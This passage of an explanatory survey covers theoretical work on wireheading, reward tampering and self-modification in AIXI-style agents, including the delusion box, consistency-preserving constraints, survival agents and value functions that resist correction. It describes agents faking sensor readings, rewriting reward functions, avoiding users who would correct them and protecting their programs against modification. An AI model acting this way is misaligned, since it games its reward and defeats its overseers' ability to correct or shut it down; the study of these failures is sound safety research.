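| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program deliberately loses and sets its sensor to always read 1. It then takes the reward as evidence that it was supposed to lose, so it assigns its loss the maximum utility. It has arranged the evidence to favour a utility function that is easier to satisfy, instead of satisfying the more probable one.

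### The consistency-preserving constraint

The two sets of beliefs disagree about the rigged plan, and Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to block it. They allow an action only if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

where C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. An agent restricted to such actions is consistency-preserving. When the program loses with the sensor fixed at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. An honest loss is allowed because both give it 1/3.

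The constraint prevents the agent from expecting its beliefs to move in a particular direction. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The average belief in u after the reward is therefore

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σ_r C(u) · C(r | s, u) = C(u)

Under the constraint, B(r | s) cancels C(r | s), and the remaining terms sum to the original belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. A self-deluding agent is like someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

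They adapt the idea from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when agents that learn their values have a reason to steer the learning, and presents an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

Everitt and Hutter's main theorem follows directly. For every allowed action, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer includes the reward. The agent evaluates states by its current beliefs about the goal, so the chess program prefers the neutral position, worth 0, to losing, worth −1/3. It still learns from the reward it receives after its move.

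The agent in the theorem would work as intended only under three assumptions. B and C must agree about rewards in every state where the sensors are honest, or the constraint would forbid honest actions. At least one allowed action must exist. And the sensors must stay honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, or it could learn the wrong utility function by accident.

The second assumption is strong because the constraint applies to every state with a probability above zero, and a realistic agent assigns some tiny probability to a broken sensor whatever it does. Applied strictly, the constraint could rule out all the agent's actions. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the constraint to hold on average, but leave the question open.

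The constraint also allows some delusions. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, the program could lose with a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. Each reward would still have a probability of 1/2, so B and C would agree, but the program would draw the wrong conclusion every time. It has no incentive to do this, and the third assumption says that it therefore won't. (Everitt and Hutter also list the swap as allowed with the original probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. By their own definition that is true only in the neutral position, because after a loss the swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.)

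The agent may still have a motive for delusion if its candidate utility functions include one of the form u(s) = dₛ(u′(s)). Such a function can fit every reward the agent receives, whether or not delusion has altered it, so no reward can be evidence against the function. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent has no motive for delusion if all its candidates depend only on the inner state. Otherwise, they hope that functions like this one have too little prior weight to matter.

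They tested the design in a world with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions. One function was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, and two fixed it at −3 or 3. The agents could go straight to any state. The reward agent always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. The other agent worked out the probabilities of ten utility functions from the rewards it expected in two states that the experimenters knew to be honest. Under most settings, its constraint allowed only honest states. The test confirms the theorem in a case where its assumptions hold by construction. Both the test and the theorem cover an agent that acts only once.

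For a single action, a designer could get the same choices by building the simplified formula directly into the agent. But over many steps, an agent that kept the same C(u) would never learn its goal. An agent that updated C(u) but always planned with the current version would expect its later self to pursue a different goal, and might try to stop itself from learning.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

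Everitt and Hutter returned to the problem with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (revised 2021), which does cover many steps. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The reward function is usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. An agent can tamper with this program, or with the feedback that people use to correct it. It can also leave the program alone and give it false input, as a self-driving car does if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. An agent in a delusion box also gives the program false input.

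The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive to tamper, but it can't prove that the agent has one.

The example for the first kind of tampering is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reward agent sets both to 1 and collects everything.

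One remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function, so that a rewritten function has no value in itself. The agent's behavior then depends on whether it takes into account that its later selves will follow whatever function they have at the time. If it does, it protects its current function by avoiding the user, and it collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on its current function, it doesn't touch the tiles, and it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

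The other remedy has the agent learn the intended reward function through a process it can't influence. In one version, which resembles Dewey's, the agent has beliefs about what the user wants and updates them based on what the user does. It visits the user as soon as possible. The designer must specify how the user's behaviour depends on the user's wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes and so can't learn the connection from data. If the designer misspecifies the connection, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

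The second version avoids this requirement. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximizes that function. What the agent actually does to the user or the tiles doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it gains nothing by tampering.

Both versions can still give the agent an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and his colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn them.

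These guarantees also require that the agent's reward function, or the data from which it learns one, affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, for example, the agent may have an incentive to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

The grid also has tiles that let the agent tamper with its input by adding fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to its camera. An ordinary reward agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. A reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations could prevent tampering by rewarding only one successful sequence of moves. But a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to carry it out.

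The more practical remedy is Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Everitt and his colleagues add that the meaning of a belief must stay fixed. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour. They show that an agent has no reason to influence its future models if it plans as though its current model would remain in use, its reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Such an agent evaluates every future with its present model, as in Hibbard's two-argument function.

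The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Everitt and his colleagues suggest that the reward function need only give reward when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. This encourages the agent to collect evidence, but a fixed threshold for what counts as clear can also encourage it to collect slightly misleading evidence.

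Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a room is clean, and it receives a reward of 1 if its confidence that the room is clean reaches 90%. With a clear lens, it will find the room clean half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. With a smudged lens, a clean room always looks clean, but a dirty one also looks clean one time in nine. The room then looks clean with probability 0.5 + 0.5/9, or about 0.56, and whenever it does, the robot's confidence is exactly 90%. The robot therefore prefers the smudged lens, even though it knows exactly how the smudge affects what it sees. If the reward were equal to the robot's confidence, as in Hibbard's average over possible states, either lens would give it an expected reward of 0.5.

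## Agents whose own program can be changed

An agent that can access its sensors or reward function may also be able to access the program that makes its decisions, and so may other things in its world. In the standard theory, nothing can damage AIXI, rewrite it or switch it off, so it risks nothing by staying permanently in a delusion box. Ring and Orseau therefore test their four agents again in an environment that can read and overwrite the agent's program.

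### The program as part of the world

A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), takes a smaller step by letting the agent rewrite its own program and letting the environment read that program but not write to it. An environment that can read the program can reward the agent for having a particular one. In the best-known offer of this kind, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way if it rewrites itself so that it can only repeat some default action from then on. An agent that maximizes utility accepts this offer.

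Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step, is offered 1 per step for the whole window, and would earn nothing if the offer were false. It accepts if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to the offer being genuine. If it is wrong, it can't learn from the mistake, because accepting replaced the program that could have learned. The theory now includes mortality, since the agent can turn into something that no longer pursues its utility.

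In Ring and Orseau's own test, the inner environment contains the text of the agent's program, c. An outside oracle, an infinitely fast computer that nothing in the world can affect, reads the text at each step and runs it. The action now has three parts, a = ⟨d, aₑ, c′⟩. The new part, c′, is the text the agent proposes as its next program. The inner environment receives this proposal but may return a different text, and the oracle runs whatever text it returns. The agent sees that text as part of its next observation.

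Because the oracle never fails, the agent can die only if the text of its program changes. In most of the arguments, death means that the environment has replaced the program with A₀, a "simpleton" that takes the same action at every step.

The agent also has to plan differently. The original planning rule assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. The new rule uses the action that the program then in place would choose:

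v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history hao, c is the program that the agent finds in the observation o, and c(h′) is the action that this program picks. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has ten steps left, and one action has a 10% chance of turning it into a simpleton that earns nothing. The new rule lowers that action's expected utility by one unit to account for this danger, which the old rule leaves out. Orseau and Ring (2012) later warned in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take very large risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its computing device or memory.

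### An agent that only wants to survive

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 whenever its program is still the original text, c₀, and 0 otherwise, and it weights each of the next m steps equally. It has some reason to explore, because understanding its world helps it avoid dangers. According to Statement 5, it will still stop exploring in some environments.

The argument uses a world with two actions. Action 1 leaves the program unchanged, while action 0 deletes it for one step, after which the environment restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward, so Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI can stop exploring also applies here. Once the agent gives this world enough weight, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if action 0 later starts doing something else.

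A rough calculation shows that this takes little caution. Suppose that, under a rival hypothesis, action 0 will now open a shelter, and without the shelter the agent will permanently lose its program halfway through a 100-step window. Trying action 0 loses one step if the hypothesis is false and gains 50 if it is true, so the agent tries it only if the hypothesis has a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. Below that, the agent stays still, and if the hypothesis is true, it loses its program.

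Ring and Orseau find it intuitively clear that the survival agent avoids the delusion box, which gives it no information about threats to its program. The exception is a world that overwrites the program of any agent that doesn't use the box.

### The reward agent becomes a survival agent

The reward agent has a strong incentive to use the box, and with the box its goal becomes the same as the survival agent's. Ring and Orseau's Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The two agents have the same horizon function, so Ring and Orseau only need to show that both agents get a utility of 1 at the same steps.

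While the original program is running, the reward is 1. The optimal agent programs the box to show the maximum, and an agent that received less wouldn't be optimal. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the original program must be running, because the only possible replacement is a simpleton that makes the box output 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact. (The reward depends on the program that chose the latest action, so it lags one step behind the survival agent's utility as first defined. This matters only at the end of the window.)

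The equivalence relies on four conditions. The agent must know its environment, and the environment must contain a delusion box. The part of the observation that carries general information must have room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so that faking the reward doesn't hide any threats. The program can only be the original or the simpleton.

The conclusion depends heavily on this last condition. Suppose the environment could also install a very short program that only keeps the box's reward at 1. In a world without threats, the reward agent would lose nothing by turning into this program, but the survival agent would lose everything. In a dangerous world, the reward agent would rather stay as it is, because the short program can't defend itself.

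Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the special case has a more general meaning, and that real reward agents with access to a box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". The best-supported part of this claim seems to be that the box removes any reason to take a risk. Suppose an agent without a box can earn 0.5 per step safely for 100 steps, or 0.9 per step at a place where it has a 20% chance of becoming a simpleton on arrival. The risky place is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 and the safe one 50, so the agent takes the risk. With a safe box, it already expects the maximum of 100, so it won't accept even a tiny danger in exchange for anything else the world offers, including the reward its designers would give it for working.

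### Prediction, goals and knowledge under threat

For the prediction agent, Ring and Orseau change the simpleton, the replacement program, so that it lets observations pass through the box unaltered. This causes many prediction errors in a complex world and keeps utility low for a long time. The optimal prediction agent then protects its program much as a survival agent does.

The change matters more than they acknowledge. The simpleton of Statement 6 feeds the agent a constant 0, which is perfectly predictable. The prediction agent's utility depends only on whether the next observation matches the prediction, so becoming that simpleton would not lower its utility. Whether death is bad for this agent depends on what its successor does with the box.

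A prediction agent that is still learning also faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It uses the box to avoid prediction errors, but it has to look at the world and risk those errors to see threats coming.

The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict because its behavior depends heavily on the goal. It may look for a safe place and use the box there for long enough to satisfy the goal. It could make a place safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may instead pursue the goal in the inner environment without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it.

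Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent is among those that become "mere survival agents", but its horizon function makes that doubtful, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal, and the agent has an 80% chance of surviving the three steps it needs to produce them. Spending one step first to become perfectly safe would reduce the expected value more than accepting the 20% risk of death. At a 30% chance of survival, the agent would spend one step on safety, but not two. Once it has reached its goal, it has no further use for its program.

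The knowledge-seeking agent needs its program too, since a simpleton can't choose good experiments. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". Statement 7 claims only that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They argue this for a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If the agent receives a predictable 0 after any modification, a surprise shows that its program is intact. But an intact program doesn't guarantee a surprise. (The paper attaches these two arguments to the wrong arrows, though the reasoning is clear.)

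Agents with different utility functions don't always behave differently, but a knowledge-seeking agent and a survival agent do in the following example. Suppose a bunker is perfectly safe but contains nothing left to learn. Outside, an agent gains 1 bit at each step and then has a 1% chance of losing its program. Over 100 steps, a knowledge-seeking agent that counts bits expects to gain about 63 bits outside and none in the bunker, so it leaves. The survival agent expects to keep its program for about 63 steps outside and all 100 in the bunker, so it stays. If the bunker were as informative as the world outside, both would stay.

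### Hibbard's Proposition 4

In these examples, it is mostly the environment that overwrites the agent's program. Hibbard asks whether an agent would overwrite its own program. If it would, a model-based utility function would offer little protection against the delusion box.

He represents a self-modifying agent by a policy π that returns two things after each history: an action a′ and the policy π′ that will choose the next action. The value of a policy is

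v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where γ is the discount per step and v(π′, ha′) averages over the next observation. The agent's policy, π\*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 says that π\* always picks itself as the next policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ is strictly better than keeping π\*. The value after an action is an average over observations, so π′ must do better than π\* after at least one observation. But after that observation, π\* again picks the best available pair of action and policy, so π′ cannot do better.

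Hibbard makes three assumptions, and each excludes a case in which an agent might well rewrite itself:

- The discount per step is constant. Without this, the agent's later self can have different priorities. The knowledge-seeking agent that always puts off opening its telescope would do better, by its present standard, to install a program that opens it at a fixed step.
- The environment can neither read nor write the program. This rules out the Simpleton Gambit as well as Ring and Orseau's second test.
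- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A goal-seeking agent that has already reached its goal gives every program the same value, so only this rule would keep it from installing an arbitrary one.

Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same requirement built in, while Orseau and Ring don't specify how their agent breaks ties.

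An agent can still learn under the proposition. It can't use its present beliefs to look ahead and judge a better way of predicting, but it improves its predictions by looking back at its history, which the framework already includes. The proof also applies to utility functions that aren't model-based, and keeping the original function helps only if it was a good one. For example, a reward agent that meets the three assumptions keeps its utility function and goes on using the delusion box, because a faked reward satisfies that function perfectly.

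### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) remove Hibbard's tie-breaking rule for optimal agents and ask which agents remain safe without it. Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by submitting a command in place of a move.

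Whether the agent uses the bug depends on two details of how it calculates value: which utility function judges the future, and which policy it expects to act there. Let uₜ be the present utility function and uₜ₊₁ the one that the agent selects for the next step. Let π be its present plan, πₜ₊₁ the policy it will actually follow after the rewrite, and h′ the history after the next observation. The value of an action is the expected value of one of these sums:

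- Hedonistic: uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)
- Ignorant: uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′, π)
- Realistic: uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)

The subscript in Vₜ means that the agent evaluates every later step with the utility function it has at time t. In the hedonistic version, it evaluates each step with whatever utility function it has at that step.

Suppose the chess agent looks ten moves past the rewrite, without discounting. It expects 0.7 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring which moves it makes.

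| Value function | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of "return 1" | What the agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Rewrites it | Becomes a survival agent |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 7 | 1 | Keeps it | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always selects the constant utility function is optimal, because it achieves a value of 1/(1 − γ) after any history and no policy can exceed that. After this change, the agent may care only about keeping its program running, or it may not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open exactly when each would happen, but it would depend partly on whether the agent still counts utility for the time after a shutdown.

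The ignorant agent is indifferent to being rewritten as the constant function because it expects to go on playing well afterwards. The danger is an accident, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if its model of the world includes the damage, as long as its value function leaves out how the damage affects its later choices.

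The realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a rewritten program would behave. If its initial policy is optimal, every policy it switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function, in any situation the agent actually reaches. This holds for all optimal policies, however they break ties, so it is stronger than Hibbard's result, which shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this weaker result is also true of ignorant agents.

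The agent doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, and can still accept a rewrite that makes it faster without making its play worse. But the proof requires the agent to maximize value exactly. Suppose a rewrite spoils the agent's play in one position that it expects to meet once in a billion games. An exact maximizer rejects the rewrite because its value is slightly lower, but an agent that estimates values to three decimal places might not detect the difference.

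Their model shares a gap with Hibbard's. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the next observation don't depend on its modifications, so the environment can't reward it for installing a simpleton. They also assume that the agent knows in advance what each modification does, and they call learning those consequences an important next step. They add in a footnote that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. A realistic agent with reward as its utility would thus refuse the command, fake its reward and protect the program that values the faked reward, which is close to the agent in Statement 6.

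An agent that protects its utility function is also a problem when the designers got that function wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist having its utility function corrected. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns its values will have an incentive to stop learning. A realistic agent may also remove random exploration from its program, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. The same would apply to BayesExp's bursts of exploration.

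The ignorant agent has no motive to resist correction, which can be an advantage. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the agent that planned realistically avoided the user, while the one that planned as an ignorant agent accepted the correction. A designer who wants an agent that accepts corrections may therefore have to tolerate one that doesn't protect itself against accidents.

### Agents that have to predict themselves

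A realistic agent has to work out what the program it might become would do. Ring and Orseau's infinitely fast oracle makes this possible in principle, but a physical agent would have to reason about a program that may be as complex as itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that approve a self-modification only if they can prove it safe. Diagonalization arguments, which construct a statement that refers to the system judging it, limit what such an agent can prove about itself. An agent whose method of reasoning is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad rewrites, while one whose method is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones.

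AIXI doesn't predict its own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. They examine the most direct remedy, an agent they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, so its hypotheses must explain the agent's actions as well as its observations. People had usually assumed that this approach fails, but few had tried to prove it.

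As a result, the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it presses A with probability 0.9 and the reward is 1 whatever it presses. Under the second, it presses A with probability 0.1 and the reward is always 0. By Bayes' rule, pressing A raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and pressing B lowers it to 0.1. The agent therefore presses A, expecting a reward of 0.9, although its choice doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, so it would be indifferent between the buttons. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it indicates and not only by what it causes.

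The evidence from actions can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's prior gives this rule a fixed positive weight, so the total probability it assigns to the correct rewards stays above a fixed positive level whatever the agent does. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which this probability shrinks to zero, and its predictions fall short of certainty by some fixed amount infinitely often.

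The proof assumes an adversary picks the actions. The harmful sequence of actions can't be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce it, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would behave badly. They also find that rescaling the prior's probabilities to sum to 1 lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment, even with the worst possible actions. Whether anything similar holds in noisy environments is an open problem.

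These theorems concern prediction and don't involve an environment that overwrites the agent, but they do bear on how such an agent would plan. Joint AIXI could hold a hypothesis under which its later actions stop following its plan, for example because something has replaced its program. But it still plans as if it were certain to choose the best action itself at every later step. This makes it an ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' terms, however good its beliefs about itself may be.

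Wyeth and Hutter compare joint AIXI with more elaborate designs. Self-AIXI optimizes only its next action and relies on predictions of its later ones, which is closer to Ring and Orseau's rule. Its guarantees require that the policies it considers include an optimal one. Reflective AIXI gives its hypotheses access to a special oracle, so the environments it considers can contain agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this design, partly because a procedure can approach its behaviour as computation increases. But the design still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

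Orseau and Ring made the most radical proposal in 2012, when they also gave up the outside oracle. In the extreme version of their model, the agent is a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the whole universe, including the agent. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

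## AIXI with a general utility function

The designers of the agents described so far each chose an objective for a particular purpose, without asking which objectives the theory allows in general. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address that question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they keep AIXI's universal prior but replace reward with any continuous utility function. They are motivated partly by safety. They cite the argument by Cohen and colleagues that a reward-maximizing agent would seek power however people administered its rewards, and they would like users to be able to specify the goal instead.

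Letting the designer choose any utility function doesn't protect the agent from the delusion box. The function still depends only on the history, so a designer who describes the goal purely in terms of observations ends up with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent again. Wyeth and Hutter's results concern when an agent with a general utility function is well defined and how its value behaves. Some hypotheses in the universal prior predict only the beginning of a history, so Wyeth and Hutter had to decide how the agent values the outcome in those cases. People had been able to ignore this question when agents maximized reward.

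### Utility for a whole lifetime

Ring and Orseau's planning rule adds up utilities from separate steps, weighted by the horizon function. Wyeth and Hutter instead assign a single number to the agent's entire history, which may be infinite. That number can be a discounted sum of rewards, or any weighted sum of utilities between 0 and 1 if the weights are fixed in advance and have a finite total.

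They say their class of functions covers the earlier proposals by Hibbard and Orseau. That seems right for fixed weights but not for a window that moves with the agent, because such an agent values the same history differently at different steps, and no single function of the whole history can reproduce this.

Without continuity, there may be no best plan. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, such as pressing a button. Pressing at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and the agent doesn't discount. Waiting until step 10 yields 0.9, and waiting until step 11 yields about 0.909. Never pressing yields 0. The agent should obviously press at some point, but whichever step it chooses, the next one would be better. (The agent with the telescope, by contrast, had a best plan at every step but kept replacing it.)

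A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps both approach its own utility as n grows. Events very late in a history then make almost no difference to its utility. For example, if the weight of step t is 2^(−t) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step 20 changes the total by less than one millionth. The button example violates the condition at the history in which the agent never presses the button. That history has a utility of 0, but for every n, another history shares its first n steps and has a utility of 1 − 1/(n + 1).

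With a continuous u, the definition of the agent is short. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after every history. Its value is

V(π) = expected value of u(h) when π interacts with the mixture ξ

where h is the complete history and ξ is the universal prior in its noisy form. The agent follows the policy with the highest V(π).

Wyeth and Hutter prove that such a policy exists, using a property called compactness. The idea is to start with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest attainable value. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on how to respond to each possible first observation, and so on for every later step. These shared choices make up a new policy. Differences between policies at late steps hardly affect their value, so the new policy's value equals the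 limit of the sequence's values.

The same construction does not give an optimal policy in the button example. The policies "press at step 10", "press at step 11" and so on have values that climb towards 1, but at any given step, all the policies that press later wait. The policy built from their shared choices never presses, so it earns nothing.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Semimeasure loss complicates the expected value in this definition. It is the probability that a hypothesis ν leaves unassigned at the next step:

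L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ν(o | ha)

A semimeasure is a distribution whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, because a program may halt or run forever without printing another observation.

No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so a list of all programs, which the universal prior requires, has to include them along with the ones that keep printing. For example, a program might print an observation each time it finds a new pair of prime numbers that differ by two. It eventually stops printing only if there are finitely many such pairs, a question mathematicians have worked on for more than a century. Even if the program has printed nothing for a year, it may still print again.

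In principle, one could still define a prior that gives no weight to programs that stop. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* compares the options for predicting sequences and proves that, for at least one choice of programming language, this prior can't be approximated even with unlimited time. Rescaling the probabilities at each step avoids this difficulty and is the most common proposal, but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

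### Death or ignorance

One reading takes the hypothesis literally. If the world may stop producing observations, the agent may die. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death in this way. A policy picks an action after each observation, so when no observation comes, there are no further actions either. (Ring and Orseau's agents died differently: the environment replaced their program, but the world carried on.)

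Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. Suppose an agent assigns a 70% chance to receiving a reward of 1 at the next step and a 30% chance to there being no next step. The standard formula values that step at 0.7, the same as if the agent had a 30% chance of receiving a reward of 0. The agent's definition doesn't specify this zero, which arises because the missing probability adds nothing to the sum.

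On the other reading, the hypothesis stops making predictions, but the world may well continue. A program in a robot's prior can run out of primes without anything happening to the robot. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability over the possible continuations of the history, without regarding any as more likely than the others.

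This leaves the agent with a whole set of probability distributions, called the core, and usually with a range of expected utilities. To choose between policies, it needs one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility function that is never negative is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to histories with a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, the integral equals the expected value. When probability is missing, the integral equals the lowest expected value in the core.

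For example, suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to a utility of 1 and 0.2 to a utility of 0.4, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. No possible history has a utility below 0.1.

- For b up to 0.1, every history qualifies, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 and this part contributes 0.1.
- For b between 0.1 and 0.4, only the assigned 0.7 counts, which contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- For b between 0.4 and 1, only 0.5 counts, which contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

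The total is 0.61. Assigning the missing 0.3 of probability to the worst outcome gives the same result: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61. Assigning it to the best outcome would give 0.88. The agent uses the lower figure, so it is pessimistic only about the probability that its hypotheses leave unassigned.

The two readings are related, because the Choquet integral also equals an ordinary expected utility in which each history that ends has the utility of its worst possible continuation. The death reading is more general, since it lets a designer assign any utilities to histories that end, as long as the utility function stays continuous. For instance, a designer might want an agent that would rather stop after finishing its task than carry on, and a worst-case rule can't express that preference.

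### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the standard value function with a small world that has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the world ends before the agent receives it. The weight of step t is 2^(−t).

An agent that always plays safe gets 1 at every step, and the weights sum to 1, so its value is 1. An agent that always takes the risk is still receiving rewards at step t with probability 2^(−t). If the missing probability means death, the value of this policy is

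Σₜ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. Both actions have the same expected reward on the next step, because half a chance of 2 is worth 1. The risky action is worse only because it may cost the agent everything that comes later.

For the Choquet reading, Wyeth and Hutter note only that the risky policy is worth more than 2/3. The exact figure is easy to calculate. The only possible rewards in this world are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. The risky policy therefore earns 2 with probability 2^(−t) and 1 otherwise:

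Σₜ 2^(−t) · [2^(−t) · 2 + (1 − 2^(−t)) · 1] = 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3

This is more than 1, so the agent now prefers the risky action. On this reading, even the worst continuation yields as much as the safe action.

Two other treatments give different values. Rescaling makes the agent certain that the world will continue, so the risky policy appears to earn a reward of 2 at every step. Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value for an infinite horizon gives the same policy a value of 0. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this definition conditions on surviving forever. Rewards count only in histories that never end, and an agent that always takes the risk has no chance of such a history.

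| Treatment of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end | 0 | 1 | Safe |
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Rescaling to a total of 1 | 2 | 1 | Risky |

The worst-case result depends on which rewards count as possible. Suppose the designer adds 0 to the possible rewards, although this world never gives it. The worst continuation is now 0 forever, the value of the risky policy falls back to 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe policy. If the lowest possible reward is c, the risky policy has value 2/3 + 2c/3, which equals the value of the safe policy at c = 1/2. The agent's choice can therefore depend on a reward that never occurs, which is odd, and a designer who used this rule would have to set the range of rewards carefully.

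Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and worst-case readings always give the same value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. AIXI's rewards normally range from 0 to 1, so the choice of reading makes no difference for the standard agent. It starts to matter when the designer changes the rewards or replaces them with another utility function.

### Why negative rewards make death attractive

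Adding the same constant to every reward usually does not change an agent's behaviour. If the agent is sure to receive a reward at each step, the total reward changes by the same amount under every policy. But if the agent can die, the constant applies only to the steps at which it is alive, so subtracting a constant from every reward reduces the total reward of a long life more than that of a short one.

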